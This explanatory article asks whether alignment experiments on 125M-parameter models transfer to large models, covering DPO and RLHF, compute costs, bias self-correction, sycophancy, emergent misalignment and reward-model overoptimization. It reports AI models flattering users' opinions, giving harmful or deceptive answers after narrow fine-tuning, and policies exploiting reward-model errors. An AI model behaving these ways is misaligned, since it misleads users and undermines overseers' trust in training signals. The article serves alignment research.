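# Can experiments on very small language models support claims about alignment methods for large ones?

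## What is being claimed when a 125-million-parameter model stands in for a large one?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of text to produce a base model, which continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions or refuse harmful requests. Alignment methods are further training procedures, mostly forms of fine-tuning, that developers use to try to make the model behave as they and its users intend.

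Researchers who propose a new alignment method usually intend it for the models that companies deploy to the public, which have tens of billions to over a trillion parameters. Many of them test the method on a base model with about 125 million parameters, which is hundreds or thousands of times smaller. Whether the result carries over to the larger models depends a good deal on exactly what the researchers are claiming.

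### The small model and the large one

Three base models of this size come up repeatedly. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019. EleutherAI, a research collective, released GPT-Neo-125M in March 2021. It is the smallest of four models that were all trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection, according to *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023). Meta AI released OPT-125M in 2022 as the smallest model in a family that goes up to 175 billion parameters. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) wrote in *OPT* that they released the family to widen access, because outsiders could query some large models through an interface but could hardly study them without the weights (the parameter values).

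The three models have nearly the same shape. *μ-MoE* (2025) gives the dimensions of OPT-125M as 12 layers, a hidden size of 768 (the network represents each token as a list of 768 numbers) and an inner size of 3,072. Each layer has two parts. The attention part, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens, has four 768 × 768 matrices. The feed-forward part, which expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 and shrinks them back, has two 768 × 3,072 matrices, together equal in size to eight more 768 × 768 matrices. So a layer has about 12 × 768², or 7.1 million, parameters, and twelve layers have 85 million.

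Most of the rest is the token embedding table, which has one row of 768 numbers for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. This table holds 39 million parameters, nearly a third of the model. A small table for positions nearly completes the count. GPT-2 small has 1,024 positions and OPT-125M has 2,048, which explains most of the difference between the 124 million and 125 million parameters that *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (Fauber, 2024) lists for them.

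Most developers of the strongest models keep their sizes secret, but the French company Mistral discloses them. It previewed Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights later that month. Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that its layers contain many alternative feed-forward blocks ("experts") and each token passes through only a few of them. According to Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, each token uses 4 of 128 experts, plus one shared by all tokens. The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters in total. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, reported 49 billion active parameters (those used for any single token), while Mistral's documentation (2026) gives 52 billion. Maier explains that the larger figure includes the embedding and output layers.

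Large 4 therefore has about 8,400 times as many total parameters as a 125M model and about 390 times as many active ones. The second ratio understates the gap because the 49 billion figure excludes embeddings and the 125 million figure includes them. Without embeddings on either side (49 billion against 85 million), the ratio is about 580.

### How preference fine-tuning works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. They started with GPT-3, a base model, and worked in three stages.

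The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote example responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using some 13,000 prompts. For the next stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with a label for the better one. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

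From these pairs the team trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the other one and $r$ for the score:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

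Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the contractors' labels as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

In the third stage the language model itself changes. Reinforcement learning treats it as a policy, a rule that gives each response a probability, and shifts the probability towards responses with a high score. The policy $\pi_\theta$ (with parameters $\theta$) maximizes

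$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the SFT model, kept frozen as a reference, and the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty against overoptimization, in which the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates.

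Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that a researcher can skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), has become the usual baseline in small studies because it is much simpler to run. It rests on a short derivation. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the objective above has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

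$Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over all possible responses, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

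$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The average is over the preference pairs in the dataset. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred response more probable than it was under the reference, relative to the rejected one. If both responses are 500 tokens long, and training raises the probability of each token in the preferred one by 1% and lowers each in the rejected one by 1%, these small changes add up over the response, and the two logarithms are about +5 and −5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common value, the difference times $\beta$ is 1, and the implied probability that the preferred response wins rises from 50% to 73%.

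No term in these formulas stands for the number of parameters. The DPO loss starts at log 2, about 0.69, for both GPT-2 small and a trillion-parameter model, because every policy begins as a copy of its own reference. The method is the same at both sizes, which is probably the best reason to expect small experiments to be informative about large models. But $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ differs greatly between the two. It determines which responses are likely at the start of training and which distinctions between responses the policy can represent at all, and the formulas specify neither.

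The InstructGPT results also give some support for using small models. Contractors preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so on this measure fine-tuning mattered more than a hundredfold difference in size. An effect that strong should be visible in a small model. However, most new methods are compared with DPO or another fine-tuned baseline rather than an untuned base model, and those differences are much smaller.

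Production training has also changed since 2022. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Large 4 went through three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the release of the weights, and that its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model completes tasks by typing commands into a terminal, rose from 28% to 41%. A 125M policy is very unlikely to complete such tasks, and trial-and-error training has nothing to reinforce when every trial fails. Small studies of alignment methods therefore tend to cover the preference stage and leave out the rest.

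### Why researchers work small

The obvious reason to use a small model is that it needs less compute, and the amount is easy to estimate for DPO. Ignoring the prompts, 60,000 preference pairs with two 500-token responses each contain 60 million tokens. Running a token through a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Computing the gradient (the direction in which to adjust each parameter) takes about four more. DPO also runs each token through the frozen reference model, which takes another two. The total is about 8 × parameters × tokens, or 6 × 10¹⁶ operations for 125 million parameters.

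A data-centre GPU can sustain about 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, though often fewer with small models. At this rate the run takes ten minutes. The table compares it with the same run on Large 4. The memory row assumes the common Adam optimizer, which needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients and its own running averages.

| | 125M base model | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
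| Parameters active per token | 125 million | 49 billion |
| Operations for 60,000 pairs | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Time on one GPU at 10¹⁴ operations a second | 10 minutes | 65 hours, if the model fitted |
| Memory for weights, gradients and optimizer | 2 gigabytes | 17 terabytes |

Many university groups have the budget for sixty-five GPU-hours, but not for seventeen terabytes of GPU memory. Computation grows with the active parameters, but memory grows with the total, since any expert may be needed for the next token. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) reported that even running the official 8-bit version takes more than a terabyte, and Lautier notes that Mistral specifies four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 GPUs for a compressed 4-bit version of about 610 gigabytes. Training all the parameters would take roughly ninety GPUs with 192 gigabytes each, before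 counting the memory for intermediate results. Researchers can reduce the memory needed by freezing the weights and training a small add-on (LoRA is the best-known technique), but the frozen weights must still be held in memory. By contrast, an ordinary gaming computer can train the 125M model.

Small models also make repetition easier, since the compute for one run on a large model is enough for hundreds on a small one. But saving compute is a reason to use small models in general, and doesn't explain the choice of 125 million parameters. By the same arithmetic, OPT-1.3B would need about an hour and three-quarters and 21 gigabytes of memory on a single data-centre GPU. A paper that stops at 125M could usually have used a much larger model.

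### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a team suspects that DPO performs worse when some preference pairs are mislabeled. The team flips a fifth of the labels in a public dataset, then trains one copy of OPT-125M on it with DPO and another with a modified loss. The DPO policy ends up worse than the SFT model it started from. The policy trained with the modified loss has a win rate six points higher than the DPO policy's, where win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a policy's response. This hypothetical experiment has a common form, and a reader could take at least four different claims from it.

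The weakest claim is an existence claim, that wrong labels *can* leave a DPO policy worse than it was before. One case at 125M proves this about DPO in general, without any assumption about large models. Extending the claim to production models requires assuming that whatever caused the harm at 125M is present there as well. That assumption is fairly safe if the cause lies in the loss itself, but weak if the 125M model was too small to tell good responses from bad ones and simply memorized the labels.

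Fauber's experiment shows that small models can learn a task from fine-tuning, although the task is chess. He asked ten language models, from 28 million to 8 billion parameters, for a legal move in each of 1,000 positions, and none of them produced any. After fine-tuning on recorded games, models of 28 and 125 million parameters learned to propose legal moves. It is now hard to dispute that small models can learn the rules this way. But the results before fine-tuning are a warning about measures, because the test could not distinguish a 28M model from an 8B model. This is a floor effect, in which every model scores near the minimum and the differences between them are hidden.

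A direction claim gives the sign of an effect. In the example, it would be that flipping more labels lowers the win rate. Applying the claim to a large model assumes that the effect has the same sign there, which is not always true. Ouyang and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, except for the 1.3B version of their main recipe. That model, the smallest they trained, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. A team that had run only this model would have reported that the recipe makes models less truthful. Such a small difference may have been chance, so it is weak evidence of a true reversal, but it shows that testing a single size can give the wrong sign for larger models.

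Most methods papers aim to support a ranking claim, such as "The modified loss beats DPO." Formally, this is a direction claim about the difference between two effects. It is harder to extend to large models than a claim about a single effect, because the difference is usually smaller than either effect, and a modest change in one of them can reverse it. A ranking claim assumes that both methods respond to size in much the same way. It also assumes that the comparison was fair at the small size, with $\beta$ and the learning rate tuned as carefully for DPO as for the new method, and that different settings would not work better on the large model.

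Applying the six-point gain to a large model requires assuming either that the gain is constant across sizes or that it follows a known curve, and testing one model size gives only one point on that curve. Win rates are also hard to compare across sizes because they are measured against a baseline, and if the baseline is a model of the same size, it improves with scale too. A six-point gain over a weak baseline is not equivalent to the same gain over a strong one. Hardly any paper states outright that its gain will be the same at production scale, but readers are likely to infer this when an abstract begins with large language models and prominently reports a percentage.

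### Three sizes in one experiment

"A 125M experiment" is often an incomplete description, because the experiment can involve up to three models, each with its own size: the policy, the reward model and the labeller that picks the better response in each pair.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used human labellers and trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model throughout, partly to save computation and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable. The reward model was therefore more than four times the size of the smallest policy and about 1/29 the size of the largest. Any trend across the three policies could reflect this changing ratio as well as policy size. This matters for alignment in particular because an optimized policy ends up exploiting errors in the reward model.

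DPO ties the size of the reward model to the size of the policy. It uses $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ as the reward, which the policy computes, so a 125M policy comes with a 125M reward model. Moving to production scale enlarges both, whereas only the policy grows if the reward model is separate and fixed in size. A result from one setup need not hold in the other, even with the same preference pairs and base model.

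The labeller is the easiest part of the setup to overlook. Small studies often take their labels from a much larger language model, or from a gold reward model, a large reward model that stands in for human judgement in an experiment. Such a labeller is far more capable than a 125M policy, so the policy is unlikely to produce a response too sophisticated for the labeller to evaluate. At production scale, people may have to compare two long programs or proofs that they could not have written and may not fully follow. A small policy with a strong labeller is a reasonable model of training under competent supervision. To model a policy that is more capable than its supervisor, the researcher would have to weaken the labeller on purpose.

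## Which alignment effects are absent or reversed in very small models?

Some effects of alignment training depend on abilities that a very small model may lack, such as following an instruction or noticing what a user believes. Without the ability, the effect may be absent, and it is sometimes reversed. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that repeated one procedure at many model sizes, though few of them included models as small as 125 million parameters.

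### How a floor hides a difference

Suppose a large model solves 50% of a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems after fine-tuning with method A and 60% after fine-tuning with method B. A 125M-parameter model solves 1% with A. If switching from A to B multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor at both sizes (1.5, because the large model's odds rise from 1:1 to 3:2), the small model solves about 1.5% with B, and the gap between the methods is half a percentage point instead of ten.

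With 500 test problems, the small model would get five right under one method and seven or eight under B. One standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, so chance alone would often produce a gap this large, or reverse it. The team would need about 400 problems per method with the large model and about 8,000 with the small one to have an 80% chance of detecting B's advantage at the usual 5% significance level. If the small model never solves a problem under either method, adding more problems won't reveal a difference. Multiple-choice tests have the same problem when scores are near chance, which is 25% with four options.

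A 125M base model can write a few fluent sentences on a theme, so researchers mostly test it on tasks that need little more, such as writing positive film reviews, avoiding toxic language or summarizing a short post. Quality on these tasks varies by degree, so even a weak model produces some responses that are better than others, and it can learn from preference pairs. Multi-step reasoning is out of reach, as are methods that require the model to judge its own output, since even a reward model of this size, trained only to score responses, can be close to chance. Long instructions may not fit in the context window, which is 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 small.

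Even when a task suits very small models, the alignment method may need a larger one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a prompt alone could reduce toxicity. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. Models of increasing size then continued 1,000 text openings, half of them toxic. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text. With it, toxicity after the toxic openings fell, and it fell further in larger models, with the larger reduction emerging at about 12 billion parameters. A 125M model is therefore poorly suited to studying toxicity reduction by prompting, though it is a reasonable choice for studying it by fine-tuning.

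### Preference training in small models

Askell and colleagues used seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. GPT-2 small and similar models have about 85 million non-embedding parameters, which puts them between the second-smallest size (42 million) and the third-smallest (197 million).

One of their experiments addressed the shortage of human preference labels by adding a stage, preference-model pretraining, between ordinary pretraining and reward-model training. In this stage the model learned from millions of ready-made comparisons drawn from Stack Exchange answers and Reddit comments with different scores, and from Wikipedia edits that editors had reverted as vandalism. The team then fine-tuned each model on a small set of pairs and averaged its accuracy over seven evaluations covering summaries, common-sense completions and five kinds of ethical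 judgement.

With 500 pairs, the extra stage clearly helped models above roughly one billion parameters and didn't appear to help smaller ones. The threshold is approximate because the nearest sizes tested were 810 million and 2.7 billion. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. A team with only a 125M model would have concluded that the extra stage didn't help.

Askell and colleagues also tested the same long prompt on models they had fine-tuned to write Python code. The prompt led the smaller models to write fewer correct short programs, but the 13B and 52B models to write more. This reversal is specific to the task. On Lambada, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly reduced accuracy at every size.

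A few months later, much of the same group found a similar pattern for training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a reward model followed by reinforcement learning (RLHF). To test whether this method imposes an "alignment tax", a loss of ability in exchange for better behaviour, they averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language.

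RLHF severely lowered the scores of small models. The 13B and 52B models scored higher after RLHF when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it did. On programming tasks, RLHF also lowered the scores of small code models and raised those of large ones, although the gains were modest and a suitable prompt did slightly better than RLHF. Bai and colleagues warn in a footnote that work on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

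Another of their footnotes weakens this evidence a little. The human feedback came from conversations with 52B models, so the preference pairs resembled what the largest policy would write, while a small policy had to learn from responses unlike its own. Some of the small policy's alignment tax may therefore come from mismatched data, and a team that labels responses sampled from its own 125M model might measure a smaller tax. These runs can't separate the effect of size from the effect of mismatch, because the two changed together.

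In the InstructGPT experiments, fine-tuning made the smallest model slightly less truthful on the TruthfulQA test and the larger ones more truthful. Bai and colleagues also found that RLHF improved large models' scores on this test, and that the improvement grew with model size. Their finding makes it somewhat more likely that the smallest InstructGPT model got worse because of its size rather than by chance.

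### Asking a model to be fair

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether eight RLHF models, ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, would avoid bias if a user simply asked them to. The main test was BBQ, a set of 58,492 questions that invite stereotypes. One describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book an Uber and asks which of them was not comfortable with the phone. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is "can't be determined".

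Ganguli and colleagues asked models each question plainly, with a request to avoid stereotypes, and with that request plus an invitation to reason about how to avoid them. Bias increased with model size on plain questions but decreased with size when the request was added. At 175 billion parameters, the request and the reasoning together cut the bias score by 84%. Ganguli and colleagues report that the ability to reduce bias when asked begins at 22 billion parameters, and suggest that it requires a model to follow instructions and to have learned what stereotyping is.

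Anyone who tested only the smaller models would have almost entirely missed the reduction in bias from ethical advice. An earlier group tried such advice on RoBERTa-large, which has 345 million parameters, and found no reduction. Ganguli and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to model size and RLHF, and possibly to the choice of benchmark.

A stronger response to instructions can overcorrect a bias. In a further experiment, the models decided whether to admit a student to a law class, and only the student's stated race varied. The 175B model favoured white students by 3% when the researchers gave no instruction. When they asked it to ignore race and to reason first, it favoured Black students by 7%. This overcorrection grew with model size and with more RLHF, so an experiment on a small model would not have revealed it.

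The 22 billion figure comes from one family of models and shouldn't be used as a general threshold. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes it. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) questions the ability itself. Its tests of behaviour and internal states suggest that models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback when they correct themselves. If that is right, Ganguli and colleagues measured something shallower than moral judgement, but it still required a model that responds to instructions, and the usual 125M base models have had no instruction training.

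### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's stated view even when the facts or good judgement don't support it. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic studied models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that RLHF increased sycophancy. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) repeated their tests on PaLM, a family of Google models. The questions concerned politics, philosophy and language research and had no correct answer, so the tests measured how often the model's answer matched the user's opinion. This rate rose by 19.8% from the 8B model to the 62B model and by another 10.0% from 62B to 540B. Instruction tuning raised it at every size.

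Papers from 2026 disagree about whether sycophancy rises with scale. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) still describes it as tending to rise, based on these older results. But *SycoPhantasy* (2026), which had small vision-language models score fantasy characters, found that sycophancy fell steeply with size (a correlation of −0.96, p = 0.002). Those two figures imply only about six models. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) also found that larger models resisted sycophancy more strongly, across five Qwen models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. However, those models span three generations of RLHF training, so the 2B and 4B models, for example, differ in training recipe as well as size.

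The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different failures. To agree with a user about politics, a model has to work out from the user's self-description what that person probably thinks. A weak model can't do this reliably, so its answers look independent. In the scoring task, a model has to notice that the picture doesn't deserve a high mark. A weak model misses the evidence and, as *SycoPhantasy* suggests, may fall back on a safe high score. If so, weaker understanding would make a small model look less sycophantic on opinions and more sycophantic on evidence. No one has tested this explanation directly across both kinds of task.

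If a 125M model doesn't pick up the user's opinion, it can't be used to test a method for reducing sycophancy, because there is no sycophancy to reduce. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the base model's high-reward responses. Changing the base model can therefore change the effect on sycophancy, even if the reward and the algorithm stay the same.

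Other problems grow with model size. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) cites findings that larger models were sometimes less truthful on TruthfulQA, because they had learned more human misconceptions, and sometimes did worse on questions with negation. Small models can look safe on such tests because they have learned too little to make these mistakes.

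### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, by contrast, may be an effect that researchers can study in small models. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Later that year, Edward Turner and colleagues reported that they could produce the effect in a model of about half a billion parameters, using datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. That model is still about four times the size of a 125M model, but it is far smaller than GPT-4o.

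Misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code seems to depend heavily on model size. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned twelve open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They trained a second copy of each model on secure code as a control, then compared how the two copies completed 240 sentences. Only two of the twelve models became clearly more misaligned in both of two runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others did so in one run. With GPT-4o included, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67.

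With reckless medical advice in place of the code, all twelve models became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. This is partly unsurprising, since several test sentences concern harm and safety, which medical advice also involves. But it fits well with Turner's result. Whether a small model shows the effect appears to depend on the training data, so a claim that the effect exists in small models may fail with one dataset and hold with another.

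Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and tested eight behaviours separately, among them deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on 3,202 items. If a model misbehaves at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ after, its score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

so a model that goes from 10% to 55% has used up half the room it had to get worse and scores 0.5. The table gives the average over behaviours and datasets, with the change in ability on three ordinary benchmarks and the change in the share of coherent responses.

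| Model | Parameters | Misalignment score | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
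| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |

The comparison includes models only up to 70 billion parameters, below the range where Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects from insecure code, and it has only one training run per model and dataset. Still, the 4B and 12B Gemma-3 models are tied, and the 8B Qwen3 model scores a little above the 32B one, which would be surprising if size had a strong effect.

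The coherence column is more worrying for very small models. The four models with up to 14 billion parameters lost 14 to 27 points, and the four larger ones lost 0 to 13. Domingues and colleagues leave incoherent responses out of the misalignment score, so a model that breaks down under fine-tuning is scored only on its remaining coherent responses. Eight models are too few to establish a trend, but if the losses keep growing as models get smaller, a 125M model would probably become incoherent before anyone could tell whether it had become misaligned.

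Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, but probably not because of its size. The team trained add-on weights (LoRA) rather than the whole model, and these weights didn't reach the mechanism that most of the model's layers use instead of ordinary attention. The team suggests this as a possible explanation, and it could produce a null result in a model of any size.

The format of the training data also matters, and may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote medical advice as Python functions and insecure code as conversational advice, without changing the content. Each time, the code version was less effective at causing misaligned answers, by 52.5% on average. They also found that a fine-tuned model behaved worst on prompts that its base model had represented as similar to the training data. Their models had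 14 to 32 billion parameters. A 125M base model may well represent different prompts as similar to the training data, in which case the misbehaviour would spread to different questions.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Several of these results involve a size threshold: one billion parameters for preference-model pretraining, 22 billion for self-correction, and 200 billion for misalignment from insecure code. Researchers have long disputed whether such thresholds are real. Jason Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some abilities are emergent, meaning that they are absent in small models, present in large ones, and impossible to predict by extending the trend from the small models. Their graphs showed tasks on which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose steeply.

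Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the metric often creates the jump. If a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right with independent probability $p$ gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the score goes from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 90%, so a steady improvement in per-token accuracy can look like a sudden one. When they rescored arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, much of the suddenness disappeared.

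Bai and colleagues had already noticed a related effect. Some of their scores rose abruptly with model size, and they traced part of the jump to listing the answer choices in the question, which helped large models and hurt small ones.

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that models should be compared by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, rather than by number of parameters. They found tasks on which performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, even under graded metrics. A better metric can therefore reveal any gradual progress a small model has made, but on certain tasks it seems to have made none.

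In practice this favours graded metrics at 125M. A team can measure the probability that the model assigns to the better of two responses, or have people compare responses directly. Askell and colleagues did the latter and found that human ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters. People can evidently tell one weak assistant from another when both would score zero on a hard test. (The ratings barely moved between 13 and 52 billion, which the team put down to hurried and lightly trained raters rather than equal models.)

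Graded metrics have their own weaknesses. DPO directly trains the policy to prefer one response over the other, so improvement on the training pairs is little evidence of a broader effect, and researchers have to test on pairs the model hasn't seen. A model may also improve on a graded metric and still be very far from having the ability the metric is supposed to predict. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a correct proof from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the probability is a thousand times higher, but the model will still almost never write the proof.

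A graded metric doesn't help if the questions are wrong. Domingues and colleagues also scored their models on the eight questions that most studies of emergent misalignment use. The eight models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on these questions, but the larger test found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Both tests used the same judges and the same cut-off for a misaligned answer, so the zero came from the choice of questions.

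### How much a null result should count

A null result in a 125M-parameter model is evidence against a method only to the extent that a working method would have shown an effect at that size. In one kind of method, the model criticizes its own draft and then learns from the revision. Suppose a researcher thinks such a method is equally likely to help or not help at production scale. A 125M model can't write a useful critique, so the small experiment will probably find nothing either way. If the probability of a null result is 97% when the method is useless at production scale and 95% when it works there, then by Bayes' rule a null result lowers the researcher's confidence in the method from 50% to 49.5%.

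A change to the DPO loss might limit how far any single mislabeled pair can move the policy. This requires a model that can learn from the other pairs, but not one that can reason or understand instructions. If the change works at scale, the chance of seeing no effect at 125M parameters might be as low as 20%, compared with 95% if it is useless. A null result at 125M would then lower confidence that the change works at scale from 50% to about 17%. These probabilities are invented, and a real team would have to justify its own, mainly by identifying the abilities the method uses and showing that the 125M model has them.

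If a team finds that alignment training makes a 125M-parameter model perform worse, an effect called an alignment tax, it can repeat the run with ten random seeds and get the same result each time. This makes the result more certain for 125M models, but it doesn't show that larger models get worse too. Bai and colleagues found that alignment training improved performance at 13 and 52 billion parameters.

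## How does model size change the quality of the reward model?

A reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer, so a small one has the same gaps in knowledge as other small models, and the policy can exploit those gaps. Larger reward models are generally harder to exploit, but more labels, cleaner labels or a better base model can make as much difference as size.

### How much of a gain in score is real

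Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe the simplest case. Write $X$ for the true reward of a response and $Z$ for the reward model's error, so that the proxy score is $X + Z$. If $X$ and $Z$ are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, the responses with proxy score $c$ have an average true reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = c \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

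The fraction is the share of a gain in proxy score that is a gain in true reward. If true reward and error vary equally, half of any gain is real, and the other half comes from picking responses that the reward model overrates.

Researchers can't observe these variances directly, but they can measure pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. The correlation $\rho$ between proxy score and true reward connects the two. In this model the real share equals $\rho^2$. For two responses drawn at random, the difference in proxy score and the difference in true reward also have correlation $\rho$, and the reward model ranks the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign. For Gaussian variables, the probability of this is

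$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

At 75% accuracy, $\arcsin\rho$ is $\pi/4$, so $\rho$ is 0.71 and the real share is 0.50. The table adds two other accuracies and shows how much each one helps in best-of-16 sampling, where the policy writes 16 responses to a prompt and the reward model picks one.

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation $\rho$ | Real share of a proxy gain | True gain from best of 16 (standard deviations) |
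|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

With a perfect reward model, the policy's true reward would rise by 1.77 standard deviations. At 60% accuracy, it rises by less than a third as much, and the proxy score exaggerates the improvement about tenfold. A weak reward model can also hide a real difference between methods, even when the policy is capable of showing it. If two methods differ by one standard deviation of proxy score, their true rewards differ by 0.95 standard deviations at 90% accuracy and 0.31 at 60%.

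This model leaves out the most important failure. In it, true reward always rises with the proxy score, only more slowly, but Gao and colleagues observed true reward rising and then falling. A real reward model's errors depend on what the response contains. If the better answers in the training data tend to be longer, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep adding length after it stops helping. Optimization also produces responses unlike those used to measure the reward model's accuracy, so a figure of 75% applies only to responses from the start of training.

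The variance of $X$ also depends on the policy. A 125M policy may write 16 responses of nearly equal quality. $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ is then small, and an error of ordinary size is large by comparison, so the same reward model can have a lower real share with a small policy than with a large one.

### Overoptimization from 3 million to 3 billion parameters

Gao and colleagues needed many measurements of small effects, which would have required too many human labels. Instead, they used the 6B reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained for InstructGPT as their gold reward model. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the other 10,000 for validation.

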